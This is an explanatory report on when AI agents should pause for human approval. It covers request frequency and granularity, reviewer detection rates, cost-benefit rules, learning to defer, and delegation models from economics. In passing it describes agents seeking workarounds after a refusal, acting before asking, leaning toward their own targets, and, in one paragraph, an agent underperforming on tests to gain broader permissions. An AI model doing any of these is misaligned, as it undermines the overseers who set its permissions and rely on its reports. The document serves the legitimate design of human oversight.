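# Human approval of AI agents' actions: how often to ask, about what, and at what cost to performance

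## What an approval requirement is

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions that let it run code, edit files, search the web or send messages. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent carries out actions itself, sometimes over hundreds of steps. An approval requirement is a rule that makes the agent stop before some of those steps and wait until a human says yes. The agent's operator has to decide which steps need approval. If too few do, the agent may delete or send something it shouldn't, but if too many do, the human spends the day answering questions and gains little from delegating the work.

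Software developers face this decision most often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. In the typical case the paper describes, an agent stops midway through a task and asks for permission to run a command or change the code, and the developer approves or rejects it. This is an approval request, and the person who answers it is the reviewer. The reviewer is often also the principal, the person or body on whose behalf the agent acts, but when the principal is a company, the reviewer may be an employee.

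### The agent loop

Agents work in a loop. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes the steps for Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. The model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It responds with text, one or more tool calls, or both. Each tool call specifies a single action with a single tool, such as reading a particular file or running a particular command. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. The loop ends when the model gives a response that contains no tool call.

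Anthropic's example is a request to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures. It reads the two relevant files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that all three pass. That makes five tool calls, of which only the edit changed the code. Larger tasks take dozens of calls.

The model proposes a tool call and the harness executes it. An approval requirement makes the harness hold the call until a reviewer answers. If the reviewer refuses, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A refusal therefore rarely ends the task, and the reviewer may object to the agent's next approach as well.

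Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, define a human checkpoint as a point where execution pauses to obtain permission, clarification or other input. An operator can set these points in advance, or the agent can request one when it is unsure. In their design, the harness can allow a proposed action, block it, clean it up first (for example, by redacting confidential text) or escalate it to a human. In their prototype, a research assistant averaged 16.8 tool calls and 1.3 pauses for review per run, an emergency-response application averaged 26.0 and 4.3, and a supply-chain application averaged 32.2 and 9.3. A script approved every request, so these figures give a rough idea of how often agents pause but don't show how people would have handled the requests.

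### A session of 200 tool calls

An invented example will help to keep the numbers straight. A small company tells an agent to update its web shop for the autumn range, and the agent needs 200 tool calls to do it:

- 150 calls only read: product files, page templates, order records, logs.
- 45 calls edit files in the shop's project, and anyone can undo them.
- 5 calls reach outside the project: two bulk emails to customers, two deletions of records in the live database, and one deployment, which puts the new version in front of the public.

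The line between the edits and the outside calls matches a difference in what can be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it, so the user can reverse an edit. It has no such copy of databases, deployments and other remote systems, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

Five in 200 is 2.5%, which is probably a little high. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents appeared irreversible. The typical example was an email to a customer. A model classified the calls, and it could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. The five actions also differ somewhat from the irreversible ones, since a company can often roll back a deployment.

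The 150 reads are not entirely harmless either. Wu and colleagues point out that a file read can expose a password. Sorting calls one at a time also misses risky sequences. Luo and Leon-Garcia note that reading a database may be fine alone but is a likely leak when a message to an outsider follows it.

### Where a human can enter

A person can intervene at several points in an agent's work, and approving single actions is one of them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) stresses that each point gives the person different information and a different workload.

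The earliest step is setting the goal. An instruction such as "Update the shop for autumn" leaves open whether the agent should delete last season's products or hide them, and the agent will decide such questions if the principal does not.

The human can also approve a plan. The agent reads what it needs, lists the steps it intends to take, and waits. A reviewer of the shop plan would see "email customers about the new range" and could strike it out, but would not see that the recipients include people who have unsubscribed, because the recipient list appears only in the tool call. A reviewer who approves each call would see the list, but the email would be one request in a long series, and Zhu and Cai warn that someone who sees every call may miss the one that matters.

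When a person watches and interrupts instead, the agent does not wait for approval. In Claude Code, a keypress cancels the running call, and a typed correction reaches the model once the current calls finish. This helps only if someone is watching and can react before the action is complete, which nobody can do when the agent sends an email. Still, people come to rely on it. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% to around 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, though people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users to begin with.

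Finally, the human can inspect the result. For the shop, that means looking over the changed pages, which will show a wrong price but not a deleted customer record. Wu and colleagues distinguish checking the finished code from checking the actions along the way, and developers handle the two separately. In their survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

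Of the kinds of control that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) distinguishes, only approval at run time halts the agent and gives the decision to a person. This makes it the strongest of them at the moment of action, but it also means that work stops whenever the reviewer is busy.

### Frequency

Frequency is the number of approval requests a reviewer receives per task or per hour. The web shop's agent makes one request per tool call, so frequency there depends entirely on which classes of call require approval.

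| Setting | Runs without asking | Requests | Nearest Claude Code mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | Nothing | 200 | None |
| Ask about every change | 150 reads | 50 | Manual |
| Ask about outside effects only | 150 reads, 45 edits | 5 | Accept edits |
| Ask about nothing | All 200 calls | 0 | Bypass permissions |

The modes come from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, and the match is approximate. Even Manual mode, which Anthropic recommends for people who want to review every action themselves, allows reads without approval. Accept edits mode still requires approval for most commands other than simple file operations, so the real count would exceed five. Anthropic also offers an auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the human's place.

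Other designers set approval requirements close to the 5-request setting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, calls for explicit confirmation before an agent sends emails, deletes files or makes purchases. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where agents read freely and edit within the user's own project by default. Submitting a computing job always requires the user's approval, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

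Users may abandon settings near the top of the table, so an operator who chose 200 requests can end up with none. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that some people switch approval off altogether because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

However, asking less often does not always save time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that in an experiment with 48 participants, confirming at intermediate points rather than only at the end cut completion time by 13.54%.

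### Granularity

Granularity is how much the reviewer approves at once, which can range from one file edit to a day's work. The table assumes the finest grain, one tool call per request, but the agent could group the 45 edits. If they fall on nine pages with five edits each, it could ask once per page, for a total of nine requests. It could also present all the changes together and ask once. Or the reviewer could set a standing rule, a decision made in advance about a whole class of actions, such as "edit anything in the templates folder". That rule takes one approval and also covers next week's session.

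Frequency and granularity are separate choices. Suppose the shop's owner is willing to answer two requests a day. She can use them to check two tool calls exactly, a deletion and the deployment, and let everything else run. Or she can use them to check two plans, each covering half a day, and so review everything in outline. Similarly, an agent whose requests each cover a single call may make 5 requests or 200.

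Claude Code's plan approval shows how the two interact. When the agent presents a plan, the user can approve it and let the agent proceed in auto mode, approve it and still review each edit, or send the agent back to planning, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. In the web shop, approving the same plan would lead to either no routine requests about the edits or 45 of them, depending on which kind of approval the user chose. People also respond differently to requests of different sizes. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

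Most of the 15 systems compared in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* request approval for individual commands or calls. Some ask only when an action would reach outside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where mistakes stay contained, and some follow rules the user writes. The permitted answers range from a simple yes or no to a yes with comments and changes.

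Even when a person approves a single call, how much they authorise depends on what that call runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that approving the routine-looking command `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code the script contains. That code could do more than a whole plan would have covered.

### The two errors

An approval requirement can fail by letting an unwanted action through or by blocking an action the principal would have wanted (a false refusal).

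Suppose that one of the shop's bulk emails is about to go to all 4,000 customers when it should go to the 300 with open orders. Every setting except "ask about nothing" puts this email in front of the reviewer. That is necessary for stopping it, but the reviewer also has to notice. The share of unwanted actions put to a reviewer that the reviewer refuses is the detection rate. If a session contains *u* unwanted actions, the agent asks about a share *a* of them, and the detection rate is *d*, then the expected number that go through is

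*u* × (1 − *a* × *d*).

Asking about more actions raises *a* but probably lowers *d*, which can be low to begin with. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the automated reviewer refused 89%. If a reviewer caught 80% of bad outside actions when five requests arrived but 20% when 200 did, the setting with 200 requests would let four times as many bad outside actions through, even though it looks stricter.

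False refusals also increase with the number of requests. A reviewer who wrongly refuses 1% of wanted actions will do so about twice per session at 200 requests, once every two sessions at 50, and once every twenty sessions at 5. Each false refusal can waste more than the blocked call, since the agent may make many more calls looking for a workaround.

Standing rules produce the same two errors even when nobody is tired. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies prohibitions first, then permissions, and sends whatever remains to a human. Actions are sorted by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. If the sorting is too coarse, the gate blocks safe actions. A rule against all email would have stopped the message to 4,000 people, but also the order confirmations.

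### Asking too late

All of this assumes that the agent asks before it acts. If it sends the email and then asks for approval, the reviewer can't get the email back by saying no. Zhu and Cai call such an exchange "notification rather than control". A late request still gives some control over the 45 edits, because a reviewer who objects can restore the old files.

A less obvious problem is the order of the steps. Suppose the agent emails customers the autumn prices, which it has permission to do, and then asks before deploying the new site, as it should. The reviewer can still refuse, but the customers already hold an offer that the old site does not show. Zhu and Cai list requests that arrive after the meaningful decision as one of the ways approval fails. In the web shop this is fairly easy to fix if the agent does all its reading and editing first, and asks about the five outside calls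 before it makes any of them. The reviewer need not be at the desk, because the agent can pause, notify them by email, and resume when the answer comes, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests for long tasks.

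## When asking for approval is worth the cost

Of the web shop's 200 tool calls, 50 change something, and the operator has to decide which of those justify interrupting a person. For a single action, the answer depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the action is unwanted
- *L*, the loss if an unwanted action goes ahead
- *d*, the reviewer's detection rate
- *c*, the cost of asking
- *f*, the false refusal rate, or the chance that the reviewer refuses a wanted action
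- *V*, the value of a wanted action

If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the reviewer misses a share 1 − *d* of unwanted actions, so the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The request therefore avoids a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*. In return the principal pays *c* every time, and gives up *V* whenever the reviewer blocks a wanted action, which happens with probability (1 − *p*) × *f*. The agent should ask when

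*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *V*.

For illustration, suppose the reviewer never refuses a wanted action (*f* = 0) and a request costs $0.50, roughly half a minute of someone who earns $60 an hour. If a reversible file edit has *p* = 1%, *L* = $20 and *d* = 0.5, a request avoids $0.10 of expected loss, so the agent should not ask. Asking about all 45 edits would cost $22.50 to avoid $4.50 of expected loss. If a bulk email to customers has *p* = 2%, *L* = $5,000 and *d* = 0.5, a request avoids $50 of expected loss, a hundred times its cost, so the agent should ask.

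This way of deciding is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. The program estimated how likely the user was to want the service, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead, depending on the expected costs and benefits. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses misses, false alarms, costs and the prior chance of failure to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures.

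*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler threshold for language-model agents: the agent should hand over a decision when its chance of being right is below 1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost). This is the rule above with a perfect reviewer (*d* = 1, *f* = 0). If labour costs $0.50 and an error costs $5,000, the agent would have to be 99.99% sure to send the email without asking. If the reviewer catches only half the bad emails, it would have to be 99.98% sure.

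### What moves the answer

Reversibility lowers *L*, but only if someone finds the mistake in time. The $20 for a bad edit is the cost of noticing it and restoring the old file. If a wrong price stays on the site over a busy weekend, the loss could be many times that, even though the edit is just as easy to undo.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions almost entirely by *L*. It recommends letting low-risk, reversible actions run, notifying an operator of medium-risk ones, and requiring approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. This is crude, but sorting by *L* alone gives the right answer for both edits and emails in the web shop, because *L* differs between them by a factor of 250 and *p* by a factor of two.

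*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of sorting in a simulation of 20-action tasks. Each method could let an action run, check it automatically, try it in a sandbox or send it to a human, and all had the same computing budget. A seriously harmful action occurred in 14.75% of tasks when the system chose which actions to scrutinise by their chance of failure alone. Ranking actions by chance of failure multiplied by the severity of the consequences cut this to 5.82%. The paper's own rule, which also weighs the resources each kind of check uses, reached 7.02% but sent fewer actions to a human (8.7% against 12.6%).

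But these results depend on the simulation's assumption that human approval removes 96% of failures and the automatic check removes 58%. If real reviewers caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the automatic check would be the better choice even for irreversible actions.

The reviewer's competence affects *d*, which multiplies everything on the left of the rule. If a reviewer always says yes, *d* is 0 and asking is worthless however large *L* is. If *d* is 13.6%, a request about the customer email would still avoid $13.60, so it would still be worth making. But *d* also varies between actions, so the riskiest action is not always the one most worth showing to the reviewer. The shop's owner can probably tell whether an email reads properly, but she may have no idea whether a database command deletes only last season's records.

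Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, examine a related problem, in which a reviewer can check only a fixed number of AI-written answers. They rank answers by risk × fixability × severity ÷ review cost, which has the same form as *p* × *d* × *L* ÷ *c*. Their test set had 720 answers, half of them wrong, and the reviewer could check 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full formula both selected almost entirely wrong answers, but about 102 of those chosen by the formula could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 43 of those chosen by risk alone.

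The formula also left more of the severe errors unchecked, because in this test these tended to be hard to fix. Park and colleagues assigned fixability by type of error and did not measure it with real reviewers. Fixability probably matters less for approval, where a reviewer can stop a bad action without knowing how to repair it.

False refusals can also make asking a net loss. Suppose the email announces a one-day sale worth $3,000, and the reviewer wrongly refuses one wanted email in twenty. The expected cost of false refusals is 0.98 × 0.05 × $3,000 = $147, well above the $50 that asking avoids. If a refusal only delays a routine newsletter by a day, *V* is close to zero and the agent should ask.

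Waiting time adds to *c*. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the cost of notifying a person, the cost of that person's answer, and the cost of each period in which the task stays unfinished. The $0.50 covers only the first two. If the shop's owner is away for two hours and each hour of delay costs $30, *c* rises to $60.50, and under the rule the agent should send the email to 4,000 customers without asking. The agent can usually avoid this outcome by asking as soon as the email is drafted and continuing with the edits while it waits.

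Wang and colleagues find that an agent with other work to do can do better by asking earlier. Their model covers agents that need missing information, and it assumes that every human answer is correct. They also prove that when several agents share one person, no ranking that scores each agent separately is optimal, because each question delays the others. In synthetic tests, a policy that accounted for these delays had an average cost 18–31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask.

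*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) shows that a robot should ask for help in fewer cases as the penalty for asking rises. After a failure, the robot can act on its own diagnosis or first consult a human whose answer is right 80% of the time. If the penalty is 1 unit per question, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis has less than an 82% chance of being right. That threshold falls to 59% at 3 units and 24% at 6 units, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

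### Estimating the chance that an action is unwanted

An operator can measure most of these inputs, at least roughly. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of reviewing a content moderation system's decisions from the time each review took and the reviewers' hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the business that customers would take elsewhere. A review cost about 64% as much as a missed error, so even a perfect reviewer would save money only when the model's chance of being wrong was above about 64%. To measure *d*, an operator can plant bad actions and count how many the reviewers refuse.

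The chance *p* is harder to estimate, mainly because unwanted actions are rare. If the shop's agent sends 300 bulk emails without a mistake, a standard 95% confidence limit still allows *p* to be as high as 1%. At two emails a week, collecting that record takes almost three years. By then the company will probably have changed the underlying model several times, and *p* depends on the agent as well as the task.

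Even with one record from each of 40,000 simulated tasks, Zhang and colleagues could not certify a limit below 0.014 on the average harm from actions that run unchecked, on a scale where 1 is the worst loss. The true average in that case was 0.0035.

Human review also hides the agent's mistakes, which Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls masking. In his example, the agent is right two-thirds of the time and a corrector catches 70% of its errors, so the finished work is right 90% of the time. Someone who looked only at finished work would put the agent's error rate at 10% when it is 33%. A log of refusals helps, but it gives only *p* × *d*, the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewer refuses one email in a hundred, and never wrongly, then *p* is 2% if *d* is 50%, and above 7% if *d* is 13.6%. Asking the agent to estimate its own error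 rate does not easily solve this, since DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found models overconfident in 66% of the cases they compared.

The table shows what happens when an estimate of *p* is wrong by a factor of ten. It adds a deployment that the company can roll back, and keeps *d* = 0.5, *f* = 0 and *c* = $0.50. The last three columns give the expected loss that a request avoids.

| Action | Estimated *p* | *L* | True *p* ten times lower | Estimate correct | True *p* ten times higher |
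|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | 1% | $20 | $0.01 | $0.10 | $1.00 (ask) |
| Deployment | 1% | $400 | $0.20 | $2.00 (ask) | $20.00 (ask) |
| Customer email | 2% | $5,000 | $5.00 (ask) | $50.00 (ask) | $500.00 (ask) |

The email is so far from the boundary that the error doesn't change the answer. The edit and the deployment are closer, and for each the error changes the answer in one direction.

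Underestimating *p* is more expensive than overestimating it. An operator who overestimates *p* tenfold may ask when it isn't worthwhile, which wastes at most $0.45 per action. One who underestimates it tenfold may not ask when asking would have saved up to $4.50 net. These amounts are small because a tenfold error changes the decision only for actions near the boundary, but they add up. If 10% of edits are actually unwanted, skipping the requests costs $22.50 per session. If the operator has assumed that an action never goes wrong, the damage isn't limited to ten times *c*.

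### Selective classification and risk–coverage curves

The one-action rule is one of a family of methods in which a system decides the cases it is sure of and passes on the rest. In selective classification, a model either labels an input or abstains. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) defines *coverage* as the share of inputs the model labels and *selective risk* as the error rate on those inputs. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers often trace the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best trade-off between the cost of an error and the cost of abstaining.

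A risk–coverage curve shows how the model's error rate changes with coverage, the share of cases it decides, as the confidence threshold varies. Drawing it involves sorting the cases from most to least certain, then recording the error rate when the model decides only the surest 10%, the surest 20%, and so on up to all of them. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that the area under the curve is roughly the average risk over all levels of coverage. A smaller area therefore means that the model's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

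With a poor confidence signal, a model may have to discard almost all its answers to keep errors low. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a small language model, Qwen-7B, on multiple-choice questions, keeping only answers to which the model gave a probability above a threshold. Holding errors to 10% meant keeping fewer than 1% of the answers. Applying the threshold to the model's check of its own answers instead raised that share to 46% at the same error rate.

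For an agent, coverage is the share of actions that run without review. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on an agent whose fast component passes uncertain decisions to a stronger model. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 cut the fast component's coverage from 69.1% to 43.9%. The stricter threshold improved very little, because at the lower one 250 of the fast component's 251 decisions were already valid and the agent could recover from the other.

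Error rates weight all mistakes equally, so for approval the curve should measure expected loss. Zhang and colleagues ordered simulated actions by chance of failure, by consequence, and by the product of the two. Ordering by the product halved the area under the curve compared with chance of failure alone, but improved on consequence alone by only 10%. This result is somewhat reassuring for operators who know *L* much better than *p*, but the simulation gave reversible and irreversible actions sharply different consequences.

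An operator still has to choose a point on the curve. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) describes two options, which are to set a maximum risk and maximize coverage, or to set a minimum coverage and minimize risk. An owner who will answer only five questions a session in effect fixes coverage at 97.5% of the 200 calls. Under the one-action rule, the operator instead adds requests until the next one would prevent less loss than it causes.

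### Learning to defer

Selective classification uses only the model's confidence, while learning to defer also takes into account whether the human would do any better. A learning-to-defer system has a classifier, which makes predictions, and a rejector, which selects either the classifier's answer or the human's. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) state in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that the ideal rule is to defer when the human is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about the case. The training data include the human's past answers, so the system can learn where that person is strong or weak.

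In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag tested learning to defer, a standard method that takes the human's strengths into account, on images from 100 categories. The simulated expert was 94% accurate on some categories and guessed on the others, while the classifier alone was 79.28% accurate overall. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 categories, learning to defer did modestly better than a simple confidence threshold, by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Outside that range, the two performed about equally.

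The basic version weights every error equally and leaves out the human's time. The approval rule adds *L* and *c*. It also replaces the human's accuracy with *d* and *f*, because a reviewer judges an action the agent has proposed instead of solving the problem from scratch.

Both approaches usually assume that the human's accuracy does not depend on how many cases arrive. Selective classification in its simplest form doesn't model the human and assigns a fixed penalty to each case it passes on. Learning to defer does model the human, but in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) criticize most methods for treating experts as "static oracles". Zhang's group and Mou and colleagues propose systems that adjust to changes in the expert's accuracy, and both teams tested their systems on simulated experts.

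The one-action rule makes the same assumption, since it treats *d* as constant. If requests about the 45 edits lowered the reviewer's detection rate on the customer emails from 0.5 to 0.4, the expected loss per email would rise by $10, on top of the $22.50 that the requests cost directly.

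## How much discretion to grant: models from economics and political science

The one-action rule requires an estimate for every action. An operator can instead fix in advance a set of actions that the agent may take without asking. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied how large such a set should be, mostly with managers, public agencies and elected politicians in mind.

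### Holmström's delegation problem

The economist Bengt Holmström set out the basic model in a 1978 dissertation and a 1984 paper, according to the annotated reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025). A principal needs a decision made, and the right one depends on a situation that only the agent can see. The agent's aims differ from hers, and she cannot use money, such as a bonus for good decisions, to bring them closer. She can only choose which actions to permit, and the agent then takes whichever of these suits it best.

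The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a principal who picks the set *D* of actions that maximizes her expected payoff, knowing that in each situation the agent will pick the action in *D* that maximizes its own payoff.

The model fits an operator fairly well, because an operator has no obvious way to pay a software agent but can easily withhold a permission. Whether an AI agent has aims of its own is a harder question, but the arithmetic below requires only that the agent lean consistently in one direction, whatever the cause.

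A principal who asks the agent to describe the situation and then decides by a formula she has announced does no better than one who lets the agent choose from the best set of permitted actions. An agent that knows the formula can work out which description leads to the action it wants, so the formula is just another list of permitted actions. Melumad and Shibano proved this in 1991, according to *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009).

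### The standard case

Suppose the web shop's agent sets the discount on last season's stock. The right discount could be anything from 0 to 30%, with every value equally likely. The agent knows the right figure from reading the sales records, but the owner does not. However, the agent has a target for units sold, so it favours larger discounts.

To keep the formulas short, let discounts from 0 to 30% be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The right discount is *s*, the agent prefers *s* + *b*, and the owner's loss is the squared difference between the actual discount and *s*. An agent that prefers a discount 9 percentage points above the right one has *b* = 0.3.

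If the owner keeps the decision, her best choice is the middle discount, 15%. Her expected loss is then the variance of *s*, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she gives the agent full discretion, every discount is too high by *b* and she loses *b*².

She can also permit any discount up to a cap *k*. The agent then takes *s* + *b* if that is below the cap, and otherwise takes *k*. Moving the cap slightly makes no difference when the agent wants less than *k* anyway. So the owner should set *k* to the discount she would choose if she knew only that the agent was at the cap. In those cases *s* lies somewhere between *k* − *b* and 1, and its average is (*k* − *b* + 1)/2. Setting *k* equal to this average gives

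*k* = 1 − *b*.

With this cap, the agent chooses freely in a share 1 − 2*b* of situations and costs the owner *b*² in each. In the remaining 2*b*, the agent is at the cap, and the right discount is anywhere from *b* below the cap to *b* above it. The average squared error there is *b*²/3. The expected loss is therefore

(1 − 2*b*) × *b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

| Lean *b* | In points of discount | Best cap | Owner decides | Full discretion | Capped discretion |
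|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 27% | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 24% | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 21% | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 18% | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 15% | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At *b* = 0.3, full discretion is worse than none, but capped discretion beats both. An owner who considered only the two extremes would keep the decision and lose about 50% more than she would with the best cap. The cap matters much less for an agent with a small lean. At *b* = 0.5, the best cap has fallen to 15%, the discount the owner would have chosen herself, so she gains nothing by delegating.

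A single cap is also the best permitted set in many cases where some situations are more likely than others. Laussel and Long (2019), in *Tying the Politicians' Hands*, give the sufficient condition that *F*(*s*) + *b* × *f*(*s*) never falls as *s* rises, where *f* is the probability density of the situation and *F* the cumulative probability. High values of *s* may therefore be rarer than low ones, as long as the density does not drop too steeply. The cap still equals the average of the right actions in the situations where the agent is at the cap.

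### The cap as a permission boundary

For an AI agent, the cap is a standing rule, such as "set any discount up to 21% without asking". To write it, the owner needs to know the range of possible situations and the agent's lean, but not which situation she is in. Governments use similar rules for people. *Delegated Contracts* (2025) models a legislature that decides how freely a public agency may buy from a supplier. Under standard assumptions, the legislature's best policy is to set a maximum price for each level of quality and let the agency offer any contract below it.

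The model applies most directly to actions that come in amounts, such as discounts, spending or the number of email recipients. A cap of 500 recipients would have stopped the email to 4,000 customers and allowed the one to 300. The model applies less well to a deletion, which either happens or doesn't, and whose harm can jump suddenly instead of growing with the square of the error.

Holmström's model also has no approval requests, since the agent may not choose anything above the cap. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) describes an arrangement closer to approval, in which the agent proposes one option and the principal accepts it if it meets criteria she announced beforehand.

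Suppose the owner keeps the 21% cap but lets the agent request a larger discount, in which case she investigates and sets the right one. This saves only 0.009 of the remaining loss of 0.054, because the agent asks only when the right discount is above 21%. Two thirds of the loss (0.036) comes from discounts below the cap, which the agent never asks about. It also won't ask if the right discount is 18%, because it would rather take the 21% it is allowed than have her set 18%.

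If checking takes little effort, she should therefore lower the boundary as well. The agent will then ask in some situations where it would otherwise have chosen freely and caused a loss of 0.090 each time.

### The ally principle and the uncertainty principles

Political scientists use the term *ally principle* both for the claim that a principal prefers an agent whose aims are closer to her own and for the claim that she should give such an agent more discretion. Anesi and Seidmann distinguish the two. Both claims hold in the standard case, where the owner caps an agent that leans 3 points at 27% and loses 0.009, but caps one that leans 12 points at 18% and loses 0.075.

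A principal who is less certain about the situation should grant more discretion. Suppose the right discount could be anywhere from 0 to 60% and the agent's lean is still 9 points. The owner's loss from deciding herself rises fourfold, to 0.333, because her guess is now much worse. Her loss under the best cap, now 51%, rises only from 0.054 to 0.072.

The owner should grant less discretion when she is less certain about the agent's aims. Laussel and Long prove this for voters who write a constitution without knowing the preferences of the politicians they will elect. Their example is defence spending, which a politician might set too high or too low, so the best constitution has a floor as well as a cap. In the shop example, if the agent's lean could be up to 9 points in either direction, the owner should permit discounts from 4.5% to 25.5%. If it could be at most 3 points either way, she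 should permit 1.5% to 28.5%. In general, the width of the permitted range is the width of the range of situations minus the largest possible lean.

This result assumes that the agent is right on average. It also assumes that the owner is more uncertain about the situation than about the agent, which may not be true of a newly released model.

Uncertainty about an agent's aims increases the expected loss from full discretion even when the average lean is zero. With squared losses, that expected loss is the square of the average lean plus the variance of the lean. An agent that is equally likely to lean 9 points up or 9 points down therefore has an expected loss of 0.090, the same as one that always leans 9 points up.

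In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply the same squared-loss model to AI agents whose aims and capabilities are both unknown. They find that improving agents' average alignment is worth more when their aims are already well known, and vice versa.

An operator might also test an agent before setting its permissions. In one model, where an agent can pretend to be less capable than it is but not more, the value of testing depends on how capability relates to bias. If more capable agents are less biased, the operator can tie permissions to test results and do as well as if she knew everything about the agent. If more capable agents are more biased, testing is useless, because a strong agent can underperform to get the permissions meant for a weak one. The operator can then do no better than give every agent the same permissions.

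### Where the principles fail

The standard case assumes that the situation can take any value in a range. Anesi and Seidmann instead allow only a finite number of evenly spaced, equally likely situations, which changes the best permitted set.

Suppose the right discount is always 0, 10, 20 or 30%, and the agent prefers a discount that is less than 5 points too high. The owner can permit only those four discounts. When the right discount is 10%, the agent wants less than 15%, which is closer to 10% than to 20%, so it chooses 10%. The owner loses nothing, even though the agent is biased. A cap would have let the agent add its bias most of the time.

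With a lean of 12 points, the best set is 6%, 18% and 26%. When the right discount is 0, the agent would like 12%, which is equally far from 6% and 18%, and in the model it then takes 6%. If the owner also permitted 12%, the agent would take that instead, so the gap stops it from choosing a convenient compromise. Anesi and Seidmann compare this with judges' instructions that forbid jurors to settle on a lesser charge when they are unsure about a more serious one.

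Here, an agent whose aims are only slightly closer to the owner's does not get more discretion. If the lean grows from 12 to 13.5 points, the best set shifts to roughly 7%, 20% and 27%, which gives the more biased agent just as many options, all of them higher. Only a larger increase removes an option. At 18 points, the best set is 12% and 24%. The owner still always prefers the less biased agent. As the number of possible situations grows, the best set approaches the standard one.

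These finely tuned sets would be risky to use. If the agent actually leans slightly more than 12 points, it will choose 18% instead of 6% when the right discount is 0. The set for small leans is less risky because it works for any lean up to 5 points.

Anesi and Seidmann also report that greater uncertainty about the situation can make delegation less valuable when the situations are not equally likely. In an invented example, the right discount is 3% or 33%, with equal odds, and the agent prefers a discount 15 points above the right one. If the owner permits only those two discounts, the agent always picks correctly. Suppose instead that the low figure is sometimes 0% and sometimes 6%. When it is 6%, the agent prefers 21%, which is closer to 33% than to 3%, so it picks 33%. To prevent this, the owner has to raise the permitted discounts, and the extra errors outweigh the added benefit of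 the agent's knowledge.

More surprisingly, a less expert agent can be better. When the permitted discounts are 6%, 18% and 26%, the agent with the 12-point lean chooses 6% if the right discount is 0 and 18% if it is 10%. An agent that has the same lean but cannot tell these two situations apart, and is permitted only 8% and 26%, chooses 8% in both. Its errors are 8 and 2 points, compared with the expert's 6 and 8, and nothing changes in the other two situations. If the expert were limited to 8% and 26%, it would choose 26% when it knew the right discount was 10%.

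Anesi and Seidmann show that some amateur of this kind also outperforms the expert in the standard case, whenever delegation is worthwhile. But the amateur has to be ignorant of the right things. An agent that was simply bad at reading sales records would probably make more mistakes.

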